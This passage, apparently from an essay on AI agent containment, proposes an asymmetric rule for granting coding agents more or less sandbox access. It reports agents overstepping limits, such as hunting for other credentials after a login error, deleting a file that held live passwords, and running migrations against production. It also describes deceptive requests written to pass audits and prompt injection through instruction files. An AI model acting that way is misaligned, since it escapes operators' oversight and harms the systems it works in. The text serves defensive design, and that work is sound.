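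Training is closer to a real penalty. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* describes a method that made models choose needlessly powerful tools less often, without losing their general skill with tools. Training against false requests is harder because it penalises only the ones that auditors catch, so a model could learn to write requests that pass an audit instead of learning to be honest. A penalty for lying also wouldn't correct the biased reasoning that Anthropic found after its break-ins, because a model that has convinced itself its surroundings are fake would believe its own request.

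Audits are still useful because they inform the operator, whether or not they affect the model. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes logs that record the user's request, the agent's actions and each approval decision. When a security tool reports something unusual, another AI agent uses these logs to investigate. An operator could also check a random sample of granted requests. If 1% of granted requests were unjustified, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The operator could then withdraw that kind of exception from every copy of the model at once, which is easier than changing the habits of a workforce.

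### Automatic in one direction, checked in the other

The cost calculation and Crawford and Sobel's model both point to an asymmetric rule. The operator grants an agent's requests for more containment automatically, but grants requests for less only after checking them against evidence that the agent didn't supply.

Claude Code already lets Claude restrict itself in a small way. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude can enter plan mode, where it studies a problem but doesn't edit the source code, without anyone's permission. In manual mode, it needs the user's approval to leave plan mode. METR's rule similarly lets users raise a task's isolation but not lower it.

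Independent evidence has to come from a source the agent can't alter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares the model to an untrusted user of a computer, and the software around the model to the kernel, which decides what the user may do. In all four agents studied, the controls on file access ran with the same privileges as the part that processed incoming text, so the two were not properly separate. Claude Code's sandbox stops commands from changing Claude Code's own settings files, because an agent that can edit its permissions can give itself access without requesting it.

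The operator can also test whether a permission is necessary, without having to judge the agent's stated reason for requesting it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for the instruction files that coding agents read, which an attacker can alter to make an agent request more permissions than it needs. The system removes one permission at a time and runs the task again in the tighter sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the task didn't need that permission, and the system marks the file as suspicious.

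The check should take into account all the access the agent already has, because two reasonable permissions can be dangerous together. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* notes that approvers rarely consider an agent's existing access or how often it has asked for more.

### The rule applied to the migration

The database migration is a hard test because the agent can't do the job without dangerous access. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes cases where agents attempted migrations against a production database that went beyond what the user intended. Auto mode now blocks production migrations by default, and Del Rosario and colleagues want a person to approve any write to a production database.

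Under the asymmetric rule, the agent would start with read-only access, and its plan would list the access each step requires. An ordinary program would then run the plan several times on a copy of the database, removing a different permission each time. The table shows how an operator might answer five requests.

| The agent's request | Evidence from elsewhere | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Return to read-only access | None needed | Grant at the next safe stopping point |
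| Write to the new database | The rehearsal succeeded, and the database's owner approved the plan | Grant until the job ends |
| Delete records from the old database | The rehearsal succeeded without this permission | Refuse |
| Skip the approval because the target is a test copy | The company's own list shows that the database is live | Refuse |
| Use the internet to download a conversion tool | An engineer can put the tool in the sandbox | Refuse, and supply the tool |

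The fourth request could be sincere. Anthropic describes it as an honest mistake when an agent takes a shared system for a test system. The operator doesn't need to find out whether the agent was mistaken, deceived or dishonest, because the company's list is the same in each case. Similarly, a record of someone restoring the backup is much better evidence than an agent's statement that the backup exists.

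The rehearsal can also make a necessary permission look unnecessary, because the agent may need it only when something goes wrong, such as when it has to undo a half-finished change. Removing that permission would make the live migration more dangerous. The operator should rehearse some failures as well, or have a person present throughout who can undo changes instead of the agent.

Even under the automatic half of the rule, a return to read-only access has to wait for one of the safe stopping points chosen in advance.

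All this might take an engineer a day or two. That is reasonable for a migration that could ruin the company but excessive for a bug fix, where the classifier and a short list of approved package sites would be enough.

### Agents that stop asking, and agents that ask too much

The asymmetric rule applies only when an agent asks. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a small folder tidied. A cautious agent deletes two obviously useless files and asks about the rest. An overeager one also deletes an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the company's live passwords. The agent already has permission to delete files in that folder, so no request reaches a reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could do its damage inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

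Strict checking may make this worse. If requests usually end in delay or refusal, an agent trained to finish tasks has a reason to proceed without asking. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and searched the system for other credentials instead of asking for permission. OpenAI's long-running model also tended to keep trying when it hit a restriction. Product settings such as auto mode can add to the problem by encouraging Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

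An operator can look for this by setting practice tasks that are impossible without an exception and counting how often the agent asks for one, gives up or tries to get around the limit. Fewer requests would be good news only if attempts to get around limits fell too. In training, a well-founded request should count as a good result even when it is denied, so that the agent doesn't learn to treat asking as a failure.

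Needless requests cause the opposite problem. Reviewing the 720 requests in OpenAI's illustration at 30 seconds each would take a person six hours, and they would probably stop reading well before the end. When ordinary actions keep triggering reviews, OpenAI advises users to adjust the boundary, for instance by adding a scratch folder to the places where Codex can write. Teaching the reviewer to approve the same request every time would leave the boundary badly set.

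An agent's freedom to request more containment can also be abused. An attacker could halt a company's work without breaking into anything, by planting an instruction that makes an agent lock itself down. An agent could also request a stricter tier to avoid a difficult job. The operator should still tighten the containment at once, since a delay usually does less harm than an accident, but should send the case to a person if the same task or document keeps prompting these requests. That person would also decide when to loosen the containment, because an agent that has just reported a danger shouldn't be the one to declare it over.
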